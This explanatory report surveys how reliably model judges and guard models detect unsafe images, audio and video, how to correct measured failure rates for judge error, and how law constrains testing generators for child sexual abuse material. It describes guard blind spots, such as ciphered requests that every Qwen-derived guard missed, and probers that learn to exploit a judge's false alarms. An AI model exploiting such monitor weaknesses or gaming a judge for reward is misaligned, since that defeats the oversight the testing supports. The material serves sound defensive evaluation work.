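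The two checks also show what a developer needs to fix. If the model can't tell a child from an adult, it needs to be better at distinguishing their voices. A model that can tell them apart and responds properly to the written statement needs training to act on the speaker's voice. More text tests would not reveal either problem, because the model would keep passing them.

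## How far model judges can be trusted with images, sound and video, 2024 to 2026

Failure rates can be meaningfully compared between media only if the judge is about equally accurate in each. A judge reading the recipe assistant's typed reply has all the evidence, while a judge of a drawing, recording or clip works from a reduced version. What that version leaves out depends on the kind of judge.

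### Three kinds of judge

The oldest kind of model judge is a classifier trained on labelled media. An *encoder*, usually a network pretrained on a huge number of images, turns a picture into a list of numbers. A small component turns those numbers into a score, which a program compares with a threshold. These classifiers are fast and cheap to run, and developers still use them for narrow tasks, such as OpenAI's detection of child-abuse images. But the classifier receives neither the request nor the policy, so it can't mark flaked almonds as a failure for one customer and fine for another. It also has to be retrained whenever the developer changes the rules.

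To use a text judge on images or speech, testers first convert them to text with a captioning or speech recognition model. A language model then applies the policy to that text. Testers can reuse their existing text judges and change the policy by editing a paragraph. However, the judge has no access to anything the first model leaves out. A transcript can omit the speaker's tone of voice, and the caption "a slice of cake on a plate" omits the almonds shown in the picture.

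The third kind is a multimodal model that receives the written policy, the request and the media together. It outputs a verdict, often with a category and an explanation. It can compare a picture with the words beside it, but its encoder compresses the picture into a limited number of tokens. It also usually receives only some of a video's frames, and its verdict depends on how the tester words the instructions. Most recent guard models for images, sound and video are small models of this kind that developers have fine-tuned on labelled examples.

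### Ten thousand labelled pictures

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested five classifiers and three multimodal models on pictures from the web and from a gallery of AI-generated images. Two of the researchers labelled each picture and a third settled disagreements. They dropped the unclear pictures, which left 10,146, about 40% of them unsafe. The labellers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

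The team scored each judge by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. GPT-4V had the highest overall score, 0.709. Q16 and NudeNet combined, the pair used to measure FLIRT's failure rates, scored 0.665 on the categories they cover.

Hateful pictures were especially hard to classify. Q16 missed 31% of them and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe pictures in that category. GPT-4V missed 14% but wrongly flagged 43%. Both missed the same 58 hateful pictures, including some with swastika tattoos.

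Several classifiers did worse on AI-generated pictures. For sexual content, Stable Diffusion's filter had an F1 of 0.833 on web pictures and 0.727 on generated ones. Qu and colleagues noticed that many of the misjudged pictures looked like paintings or were grids of small images. To test whether these features caused errors, they repainted real photographs in an oil-painting style at six strengths and rearranged them into grids of three sizes. Three classifiers trained only on real photographs generally made more mistakes as the style grew stronger and the grid finer, though only 17 photographs and 153 variations passed the team's check that the content had not changed.

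GPT-4V and its score are long out of date, but the trouble with paintings and grids is still a reason to validate a judge on the output of the generator under test. Good results on photographs may not carry over.

### Scoring answers about pictures

Röttger and colleagues compared eight judges from 2024 with human labels on all 4,000 answers that ten vision-language models gave to the MSTS picture prompts. The human labellers found about 181 of the answers (4.5%) unsafe. A judge that labelled every answer safe would have agreed with them 95.5% of the time, so agreement rate alone is a poor measure of a judge when unsafe answers are rare.

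The last column of this table gives the failure rate that a tester relying on each judge would have reported instead of 4.5%. These rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.68 | 5.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.52 | 0.52 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.91 | 22 |
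| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.54 | 0.20 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.57 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| LlavaGuard 34B | 0.07 | 0.05 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.02 | 0.10 | 23 |

Claude would have reported the right rate of unsafe answers only because its errors happened to cancel out. It missed about half of the unsafe answers, and about half of the answers it flagged were safe. A developer who read the flagged answers to find out what to fix would have spent about half the time on answers with nothing wrong.

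### Guard models for images

LlavaGuard did poorly on MSTS but well in its developers' own tests. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *LlavaGuard*, report that the 7-billion-parameter version caught 91% of unsafe pictures in a test set labelled by people, with a precision of 88%. In a separate check on more varied pictures, people agreed with 88% of its ratings. MSTS used a different version, but the difference in task probably matters more. LlavaGuard learned to judge pictures, but the danger in MSTS lay in the answers, such as one that encouraged someone to drink the bleach shown in a harmless photograph.

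Helff and colleagues also checked whether guards follow a changed policy. They took unsafe pictures and rewrote the policy to permit the category each one fell under, so the correct verdict became "safe". Their combined scores imply that LlavaGuard 7B got about 89% of these cases right and another guard, ImageGuard, about 17%. Llama Guard 3 Vision got essentially all of them right, but only because it labelled nearly every picture safe. Under the original policy, it caught just 0.6% of the unsafe pictures.

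Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) also takes a written policy, though its developers trained it on only three: sexual content, violence and danger. On Google's synthetic test pictures it caught about 90% of violations of each policy, with a precision of 80% for violence, 88% for sexual content and 96% for danger. When the developers relabelled part of UnsafeBench under these policies, many "unsafe" pictures became acceptable, so a judge can score badly on someone else's test because it applies different rules. That doesn't explain the whole gap, however, since even with the new labels ShieldGemma 2's F1 for sexual content was 64%, against 89% on Google's own pictures.

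In Meta's in-house tests, reported in the model card for *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the guard caught 69% of unsafe answers to English text prompts but only 41% when the prompt included one picture. It wrongly flagged 11% of safe answers to the text prompts and 9% of safe answers to the prompts with a picture. A failure rate measured with this guard would therefore look lower for picture prompts even if the target model failed equally often on both.

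Newer guards do better on some material. *SingGuard* (2026) tests guards on pictures with no text. Llama Guard 3 Vision recognised almost no weapons, with an F1 of 0.0025, and Llama Guard 4 scored below 0.7 on most of the picture sets. The paper's own guard, also called SingGuard, scored 1.0 on violence. No guard scored above 0.87 on hateful memes, which require the judge to combine the words, the picture and some knowledge of the group under attack.

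### Guard models for video and mixed media

Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *SafeWatch*, built a video guard with 8 billion parameters. It works in four steps:

1. A small network divides the video into events, and the guard takes one frame from each, which avoids some of the gaps left by evenly spaced frames.
2. The guard encodes each rule of the written policy separately, so the order of the rules can't affect the verdict.
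3. For each rule, it keeps only the most relevant parts of the frames.
4. It writes a description of the video, marks the rules that the video breaks and explains why.

SafeWatch averaged 72.6% accuracy across six categories of real videos, compared with 43.4% for GPT-4o. Its lead was much smaller on content its training had not covered, such as videos unsuitable for children, where it scored 81.8% and GPT-4o scored 77.0%.

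SafeWatch was trained and tested on videos labelled in the same way, so part of its lead may come from having learned the labelling models' patterns. Several models proposed and debated a label for each video, a stronger model decided whether they had reached a consensus, and people checked samples from each batch.

A guard's name also doesn't reliably indicate which media it reads. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents a compact NVIDIA guard for text, images, documents and screenshots. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tested that guard and SingGuard on requests that combined text with video, but gave them only the text. Their scores on those requests therefore measure only how well they judge the text.

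*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), the broadest comparison so far, tested 15 general-purpose models and guards as judges on about 184,000 requests from 37 sources. On average, the judges caught 86% of harmful requests in text, 89% in images and 90% in audio, but only 42% in video without accompanying text. They caught 93% when text and sound accompanied the video, perhaps because the words revealed the request.

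The team then replaced the harmful pictures with blank ones and the harmful recordings with silence. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small general-purpose model, still flagged 99% of the blank pictures and all the silent recordings. A guard called MultiGuard flagged 79% of the blank pictures and 84% of the silent recordings. MultiGuard also had the highest score for detecting jailbreaks, but a judge that flags most of its inputs can get a high score more easily.

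In another test, the team paired harmless media with wording typical of jailbreaks, such as a request to explain the activity in the picture. The judges wrongly flagged 46% of the requests with pictures, 39% of those with video and 29% of those with audio. Many judges evidently react to the phrasing and give too little weight to the media. The judges also caught only 39% of requests that combined harmless text with a harmless picture to make something dangerous.

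### Judges of speech

Most of the 2026 speech tests still use text judges. In their RedVox tests, Savoldi and colleagues gave the judge, GPT-5.5, a transcript of the spoken request and the target's reply. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compares a text judge with one human expert on 150 answers. Their verdicts matched on 85% of the answers overall, with 94% for fairness, 82% for safety and 80% for security.

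*SpeechJBB* (2026), which tests requests that switch between languages, shows more clearly where such judges go wrong. Two people labelled 180 outputs as refusals, deflections (replies that avoid the request without refusing it) or successful jailbreaks. They agreed with each other on 86.7% of the outputs, and the judge agreed with them on 85%. Refusals and jailbreaks were almost never confused. Of the 24 disagreements between the two people, 21 were about whether an output was a deflection or a jailbreak. Refusal rates from this judge are therefore dependable, but a failure rate that counts only jailbreaks depends on separating them from deflections, which people also found difficult.

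Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, tested model judges that take audio input. They made 24,000 variants of 100 harmless spoken dialogues, each with one turn replaced by an unsafe one in synthetic speech, at one of five levels of severity. Five people listened to a sample of 160 dialogues. They recognised 97% of the unsafe ones but also flagged 15% of the safe ones, so human labels also contain errors.

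Each judge rated safety from 0 to 1. The researchers scored each judge by how far its average rating fell when a dialogue contained an unsafe turn, using the severity level where it fell least. A text model given a perfect transcript scored highest, at 0.457, while three models that could process audio scored between 0.23 and 0.28.

This is only limited evidence in favour of text, because the unsafe turns were unsafe in their wording and real products rarely have perfect transcripts. The text model's figure dropped to about 0.28 with transcripts from Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, although the better version of Whisper got only about 2% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that the danger often lies in a few words, so one recognition error can remove all the evidence.

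Judges that received both sound and transcript were better at ranking hateful and deceptive turns by severity. The researchers also scrambled the recordings to make the words unintelligible while keeping the rhythm and loudness. Some judges still responded to the sound, but not in a consistent direction, so a judge that can detect tone of voice may still misinterpret it.

### Calculating the true failure rate

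Two numbers describe a judge's errors. *Sensitivity*, another name for recall, is the share of real failures that the judge flags. *Specificity* is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. If $\theta$ is the true failure rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the measured rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Suppose the recipe assistant draws 10,000 pictures, and 200 of them, or 2%, contain nuts when they shouldn't. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 160 of those 200 and 196 of the 9,800 acceptable pictures. The measured rate is therefore 3.56%, and 55% of the flagged pictures are false alarms.

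As with OpenAI's voice classifier, precision falls when failures are rarer than in the test. Two-thirds of the pictures in ShieldGemma 2's test for danger were violations. If only 2% were violations and the error rates stayed the same, the model's precision would be about 18% instead of 96%. Llama Guard 4 has a 9% false-alarm rate on picture prompts, so a target that never failed would appear to fail 9% of the time.

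A tester who knows the judge's errors can solve the equation for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For the recipe assistant, this gives $(0.0356 - 0.02)/0.78 = 0.02$, which is correct. The formula, named after Rogan and Gladen, dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for model judges, estimating the two error rates from a human-labelled sample, and reporting a confidence interval around the result.

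When failures are rare, a small error in the judge's assumed specificity greatly changes the corrected rate. A tester who assumed a specificity of 0.98 would calculate a true rate of 3.3% if it were really 0.97, and 0.7% if it were 0.99. To measure a specificity of 0.98 to within half a percentage point, the tester would need human labels for about 3,000 acceptable outputs, and few studies have that many. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to comments on scientific papers, estimates specificity from 94 examples. The judge got 91 right, which is compatible with a specificity from about 0.91 to 0.99. That uncertainty would be much larger than a rate such as the 1.09% for ChatGPT Images 2.5.

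The formula can give a negative failure rate if the judge flags fewer outputs than its assumed false-alarm rate alone would produce. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula also becomes unstable when its denominator is small. For Llama Guard 4 with single pictures, the denominator is 0.41 + 0.91 − 1 = 0.32, so an error of one point in the measured rate becomes one of about three points in the corrected rate.

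*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that testers can measure a judge's errors once and reuse the numbers for every target only if the judge has the same error rates on each. Comparisons between targets are then fairly safe even without the correction, because the false alarms largely cancel out. With the judge above, a true fall from 3% to 2% would appear as a fall of 0.78 points, which is too small but in the right direction. Two common arrangements break the assumption of equal error rates.

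### When judge and target share an encoder

Llama Guard 4 uses the same vision encoder as Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, the models Meta designed it to protect. If that encoder turns a jar of almond butter and a jar of peanut-free caramel spread into nearly the same numbers, neither the guard nor the model it protects can tell them apart, however well each reasons afterwards.

Suppose the recipe assistant overlooks nuts in 50 of 1,000 photographs. A judge with a different encoder might misread five of those 50 and report 45 failures. A judge with the assistant's encoder might misread 40 and report ten, so the measured failure rate would be 1% instead of 5%. That judge could still have a sensitivity of 0.90 on a general test set, because most pictures in the set would not confuse the encoder. The correction formula would then use 0.90 instead of the correct 0.20.

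None of these studies measured how often a target and its judge misread the same picture, but Omni-UBench provides indirect evidence. The OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni families of guards both descend from Qwen2.5-Omni. One of the text test sets disguises harmful requests with ciphers. All four guards from these families caught none of the requests, nor did the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught all of them. The guards' extra training evidently did not add an ability that the original model lacked.

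Using several judges doesn't correct for a weakness they all share. Four of the five classifiers in UnsafeBench use CLIP as their encoder, so agreement among those four is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent classifiers would be.

### When the prober learns the judge's mistakes

A prober in a feedback loop gets the same reward for a false alarm as for a real failure. In the worked example, 55% of the pictures the judge flagged were false alarms before any training. If training made every kind of flagged probe more common by the same factor, until the judge flagged 60% of the pictures, only about 27% of all the pictures would be real failures. That share would be smaller if false alarms were easier to reproduce than real failures, as pictures of beige cushions might be when the judge is a nudity classifier.

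The correction formula makes the estimate less accurate here. With the old error rates, it turns the measured 60% into a "true" rate of 74%, although the real rate is about 27%. The judge's specificity on these probes has fallen from 0.98 to about 0.55 because the prober has sought out the acceptable pictures that the judge gets wrong. Such false alarms could partly explain why ADVPIE's failure rate was so much higher under its own judge than under human review, although stricter human standards could also account for some of the gap.

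Failures that the judge misses have a less visible effect. The prober gets no reward for them, so it learns to avoid them. If a judge overlooks violence in paintings, the prober will stop requesting paintings. The final set of probes will then contain few examples that could reveal the weakness, and a tester who checks only the flagged outputs would not find it.

### What the remedies achieved

The most dependable remedy is for people to check a sample, but some samples are much more informative than others. In the example of 10,000 pictures, checking all 356 flagged ones would find the 160 real failures among them. The 40 missed failures are scattered among the other 9,644 pictures, so a random check of 300 of those would find about one. Finding missed failures therefore takes much more work than removing false alarms.

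If people label a random sample of the target's own outputs, the tester no longer has to assume that the judge's errors carry over from other targets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes an estimator called PPI++ that starts with the human result and adjusts it:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

Suppose people find failures in 3.0% of a sample of 500 pictures, and the judge flags 4.6% of the same sample. The judge flags only 3.56% of all the pictures, so the sample probably contained more failures than usual by chance. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate falls to about 2.0%. The tester chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so $\lambda$ is near zero when the judge's verdicts barely correlate with the human labels.

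Adding more judges can also mean missing more real failures. Suppose two judges, each with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, make independent errors, and an output counts as a failure only when both flag it. False alarms drop from 55% of flagged outputs with one judge to about 3% with two, but the share of real failures missed rises from 20% to 36%. The benefit of a second judge is smaller when the two share weaknesses.

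Agreement among several judges can give some confidence in their comparisons of models. On five parts of VoxSafeBench, Wang and colleagues had three language models and three people label the same replies to spoken requests. The language models ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, and the score for any one tested model differed by at most 5.5 points between sources of labels. The judges had to decide whether each reply took account of the speaker or the surroundings, which a judge can often tell from the words.

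The wording of a judge's instructions can affect how well it performs. In UnsafeBench, GPT-4V's F1 score was 0.61 when it was asked only whether a picture was safe. Listing the forbidden content raised the score to 0.68, and telling the model to disregard its own idea of "unsafe" raised it to 0.71. Ivry and Watanabe compared five styles of instruction for judging speech. Scored examples most often gave the best detection of unsafe turns, while a detailed rubric was among the best for ranking them by severity. For 14 of 24 combinations of judge and input, no single style was best at both tasks.

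Developers can also train a judge on its likely mistakes. For ShieldGemma 2, Google generated image prompts that an earlier guard model misjudged, using a larger Gemini model to decide the correct labels. Training on the resulting images raised F1 scores for danger and violence by two to three points but made no difference for sexual content. Like adversarial testing, this method searches for errors, but it can't correct those that Gemini also makes.

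Reasoning judges write out an analysis before giving a verdict. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) reports an average score of 92.4% on image prompts for its 7-billion-parameter guard, against 76.1% for an earlier reasoning guard that handled only text and images. In Omni-UBench, the new guard flagged no blank pictures and only 2% of silent recordings. However, it wrongly flagged 74% of harmless pictures paired with suspicious wording, and it flagged only 8% of harmful videos presented without text.

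## Tests whose output is illegal to create or keep, from 2025

Researchers who test text models can usually keep everything the models write, and those who test image generators for gore keep the pictures. They can't keep sexual images of children, known as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because possessing them is a crime in most countries, many of which make no exception for research.

This affects every stage of the usual loop. If the target fails, the tester has made an illegal picture. Saving it for a human judge is possession, and sending it to a second labeller may count as distribution. A better prober increases the legal risk, because each success is another potential offence. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), companies in Britain were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested for such output. Developers therefore could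 not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

### Testers in the United States

Creating or possessing CSAM is illegal in the United States, so OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) treats red teaming a model with such material as illegal too, even if the material is simulated. The company accepts that the ban protects children but says it also makes safeguards harder to test.

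Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, concluded that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated material but not all of it, and that faked pornographic images of teenage girls are not protected. This distinction does little to help testers, because they learn which kind of image a generator makes only after it has made one. Pfefferkorn expected platforms to report everything, which would overload a system that already received more than 30 million reports a year.

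Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has since proposed a federal safe harbor that would let companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes the proposal. In January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent, she called in *The New York Times* for immediate congressional hearings on the proposal, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*.

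Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes a passage of that essay arguing that current law doesn't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this frightens companies away from testing. The blog's author agreed but doubted that xAI had much interest in making its model safer. A safe harbor would help only developers who want to test. It would also need some way to stop offenders from claiming to be testers.

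OpenAI has supported a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which it says would give clear protection to responsible efforts to detect and reduce harmful AI-generated content. But a state law can't protect a tester from federal prosecution.

### The British testing defence

In November 2025 the UK government announced that ministers would be able to authorise AI developers and charities as testers, including the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove abuse images online. According to the foundation's figures in the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025.

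The memorandum sets out how the defence would work:

1. Ministers draft regulations that create the defence, and Parliament has to approve them.
2. The Secretary of State authorises particular testers and can attach conditions, charge fees to recover costs, and change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Parliament doesn't vote on individual authorisations.
3. An authorised tester then has a defence to the listed offences while investigating whether a technology can create prohibited material.
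4. The regulations can make it a crime, punishable by a fine, for a tester to break the conditions.

The government left the details to regulations because it expected the technology, and so the testing rules, to keep changing. So the Act doesn't have to include the conditions that matter most to a tester, such as who may look at an image and how soon it must be deleted.

The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). Section 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lists the offences the defence can cover, came into force on 29 June. The offences include making and possessing indecent photographs of children, possessing extreme pornography, and several offences involving intimate images of adults. To be protected, a tester also needs an authorisation, and the regulations must be in place.

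Section 72 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "child sexual abuse image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence had not come into force as of August 2026. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes the offence as targeting models optimised to create CSAM. But the wording also covers a program made for "facilitating" the creation of such images, which could arguably include a prober trained to obtain them from someone else's generator. Section 112 lists the new offence, so regulations could protect an authorised tester's software as well as its output.

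The defence permits testing but doesn't require it. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. The defence also doesn't apply abroad, so a company with authorised testers in London would still have to follow American law if its staff in California ran the same test.

### What testers can do instead

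The simplest substitute is to test whether a system refuses written requests. OpenAI uses text classifiers to check requests to ChatGPT Images 2.0 before the system generates an image. A tester can run those classifiers with the generator disconnected, so that no picture exists. If 1% of openly abusive requests get through, at most 1% of all such requests could have led to an illegal picture. The true figure might be far lower, because the generator might have drawn something harmless or a later filter might have caught the result.

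That limit applies only to the requests in the test. Innocent wording can also produce harmful pictures, as FLIRT and Adversarial Nibbler showed for other kinds of content. A test of refusals can't find those cases because the request contains nothing to refuse.

A second substitute is to test for two concepts separately, because generators can combine concepts they learned apart. A model that has learned astronauts and horses from separate photographs can draw an astronaut on a horse. Developers can therefore try to prevent a combination by keeping one of its concepts out of the model. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* says that the company, which makes video generators, screens its training data for sexual content involving adults as well as minors. Testers can check whether a model trained on data screened this way produces sexual images of adults, and separately whether it draws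 children in ordinary scenes.

If the model can't produce sexual content at all, it is unlikely to produce the illegal combination. But filters miss some training images, and researchers don't yet know how few a generator needs to learn a concept. If the model can produce both concepts separately, the test doesn't show whether safety training stops it from combining them. Even testing for adult sexual content carries some legal risk, since a generator may draw a person who looks younger than the tester asked for.

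Automatic checks go further by classifying the picture itself. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a commercial classifier that permanently deletes each image or video as soon as it is encoded, before classifying it. A tester could connect such a tool to a generator and receive only a count of suspected failures.

Deleting a picture avoids keeping it, but the generator has still created it, which OpenAI considers illegal in the United States. Deletion also means that nobody can check the classifier's verdicts afterwards. Suppose the classifier flags 30 of 100,000 pictures. If it wrongly flags three acceptable pictures in every 10,000, all 30 could be false alarms. If the test were for nudity or gore, a tester could look at the 30 pictures to find out. Here the tester has to assume that the classifier's error rate in someone else's test also applies to this generator's pictures. That assumption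 is less likely to hold if the prober learns from the classifier's verdicts.

The remaining option is to work through a specialist body. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-safety tools, offers red teaming to AI companies. Specialists know how offenders behave, which an ordinary tester shouldn't have to learn. They aren't automatically allowed to create new images, even with that expertise, and the Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* advises testers to be realistic while staying within the law. Other researchers usually can't repeat such tests, and the results apply only to the model version the developer supplied.

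Companies rarely say publicly which of these methods they used. Runway says it tests thoroughly "to the extent legally permissible", which could mean anything from a list of refused requests to a full trial of the generator.

### OpenAI's classifier

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier for CSAM, free to organisations it approves. The usual tool, hash matching, compares an upload with digital fingerprints of known images, so it can't recognise new ones. A classifier estimates whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse. OpenAI's classifier also indicates whether the image may be AI-generated.

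OpenAI (2026) published a model card with it. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, says in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that the card is the first for any CSAM classifier.

OpenAI could not collect and label its own images as the UnsafeBench team did. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the American reporting hub, let OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. Those cases contain only abuse that somebody detected. If earlier tools tended to miss certain kinds of image, those images will probably be scarce in the data too, and the test will understate how many the new classifier misses.

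OpenAI evaluated the classifier offline, on labelled images kept out of training, and online, on images that users had uploaded. The offline test can measure how many abusive images the classifier misses, because the labels are known. But the precision measured offline doesn't apply to real uploads, where abusive images are much rarer.

In the online evaluation, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. It also reported that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The second figure follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes each flag 1/0.52, or 1.92, times as likely to be correct. If 20% of the old tool's flags were correct,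 about 38% of the new tool's would be, but if only 5% were correct, the new tool's figure would be about 10%.

The comparison doesn't reveal how many images both tools missed. Reviewers would have to search through an enormous number of ordinary uploads to find them. A developer could estimate the total from the overlap between the tools. If one tool finds $n_1$ abusive images, the other finds $n_2$ and they have $m$ in common, the estimated total is

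$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If each tool found 200 images, 160 of them found by both, the estimated total would be 250, so each tool would have missed 50. The formula assumes that the tools make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to miss the same images, the real number of misses is higher.

Three companies tried the classifier before its release. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which is a measure of precision. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends partly on the company's own rules for banning people. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of drawings and animations that sexualise children. These figures measure different things, so a company choosing a threshold for its own service can't combine them into a single measure of accuracy.

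### Unequal detection rates

The model card breaks down results by estimated age, race and sex. The main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 38.7% of those images, roughly 2.5 to 4 times the share it missed for the other groups.

An overall average could easily have hidden this. If one image in ten belonged to the first group and the classifier caught 88% of the rest, its average would be 85.3%, less than three points lower.

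Rodriguez and colleagues warn that abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected if the test set resembles real cases. They credit OpenAI with revealing the gap and expect it to find the cause and show improvement. They add that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance, which makes the cause harder to identify. Other developers of such classifiers publish no comparable figures, so nobody can say whether their tools do better.

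The gap would also distort tests of image generators that use this classifier as the judge. Suppose a generator failed equally often for children of every race, and the classifier's detection rates on its output were the same as in OpenAI's test. The classifier would miss more of the failures involving Black children, so the measured failure rate for pictures of them would be 27% to 32% lower than for the other groups. A developer might wrongly conclude that the generator was safer for Black children.

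ROOST notes that the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun its own research into the accuracy of detection tools. ROOST praises the card, but it was a partner in the launch, since its free review software, Coop, included the classifier from the first day. Camille François of ROOST also co-wrote the article by Rodriguez and colleagues. Their criticism of the racial gap is therefore more informative than their general approval.

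### The people who look at the images

Confirming any figure in these evaluations requires someone to look at the images. Rodriguez and colleagues describe mental health risks for investigators who see large amounts of traumatic content, and note that each viewing harms the children in the images again. Thorn includes planning for staff wellbeing in its services to AI companies. OpenAI limits exposure by sending material to its human experts only after a classifier has flagged it.

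A more precise classifier reduces reviewers' workload more than their exposure to abusive images. With 48% fewer flags, reviewers have about half as many images to check, but nearly all the images removed from the queue are harmless, so they still see about as many abusive images as before. Hash matching does more to limit repeated exposure, because once a reviewer has confirmed an image, software can recognise later copies without anyone looking at them.
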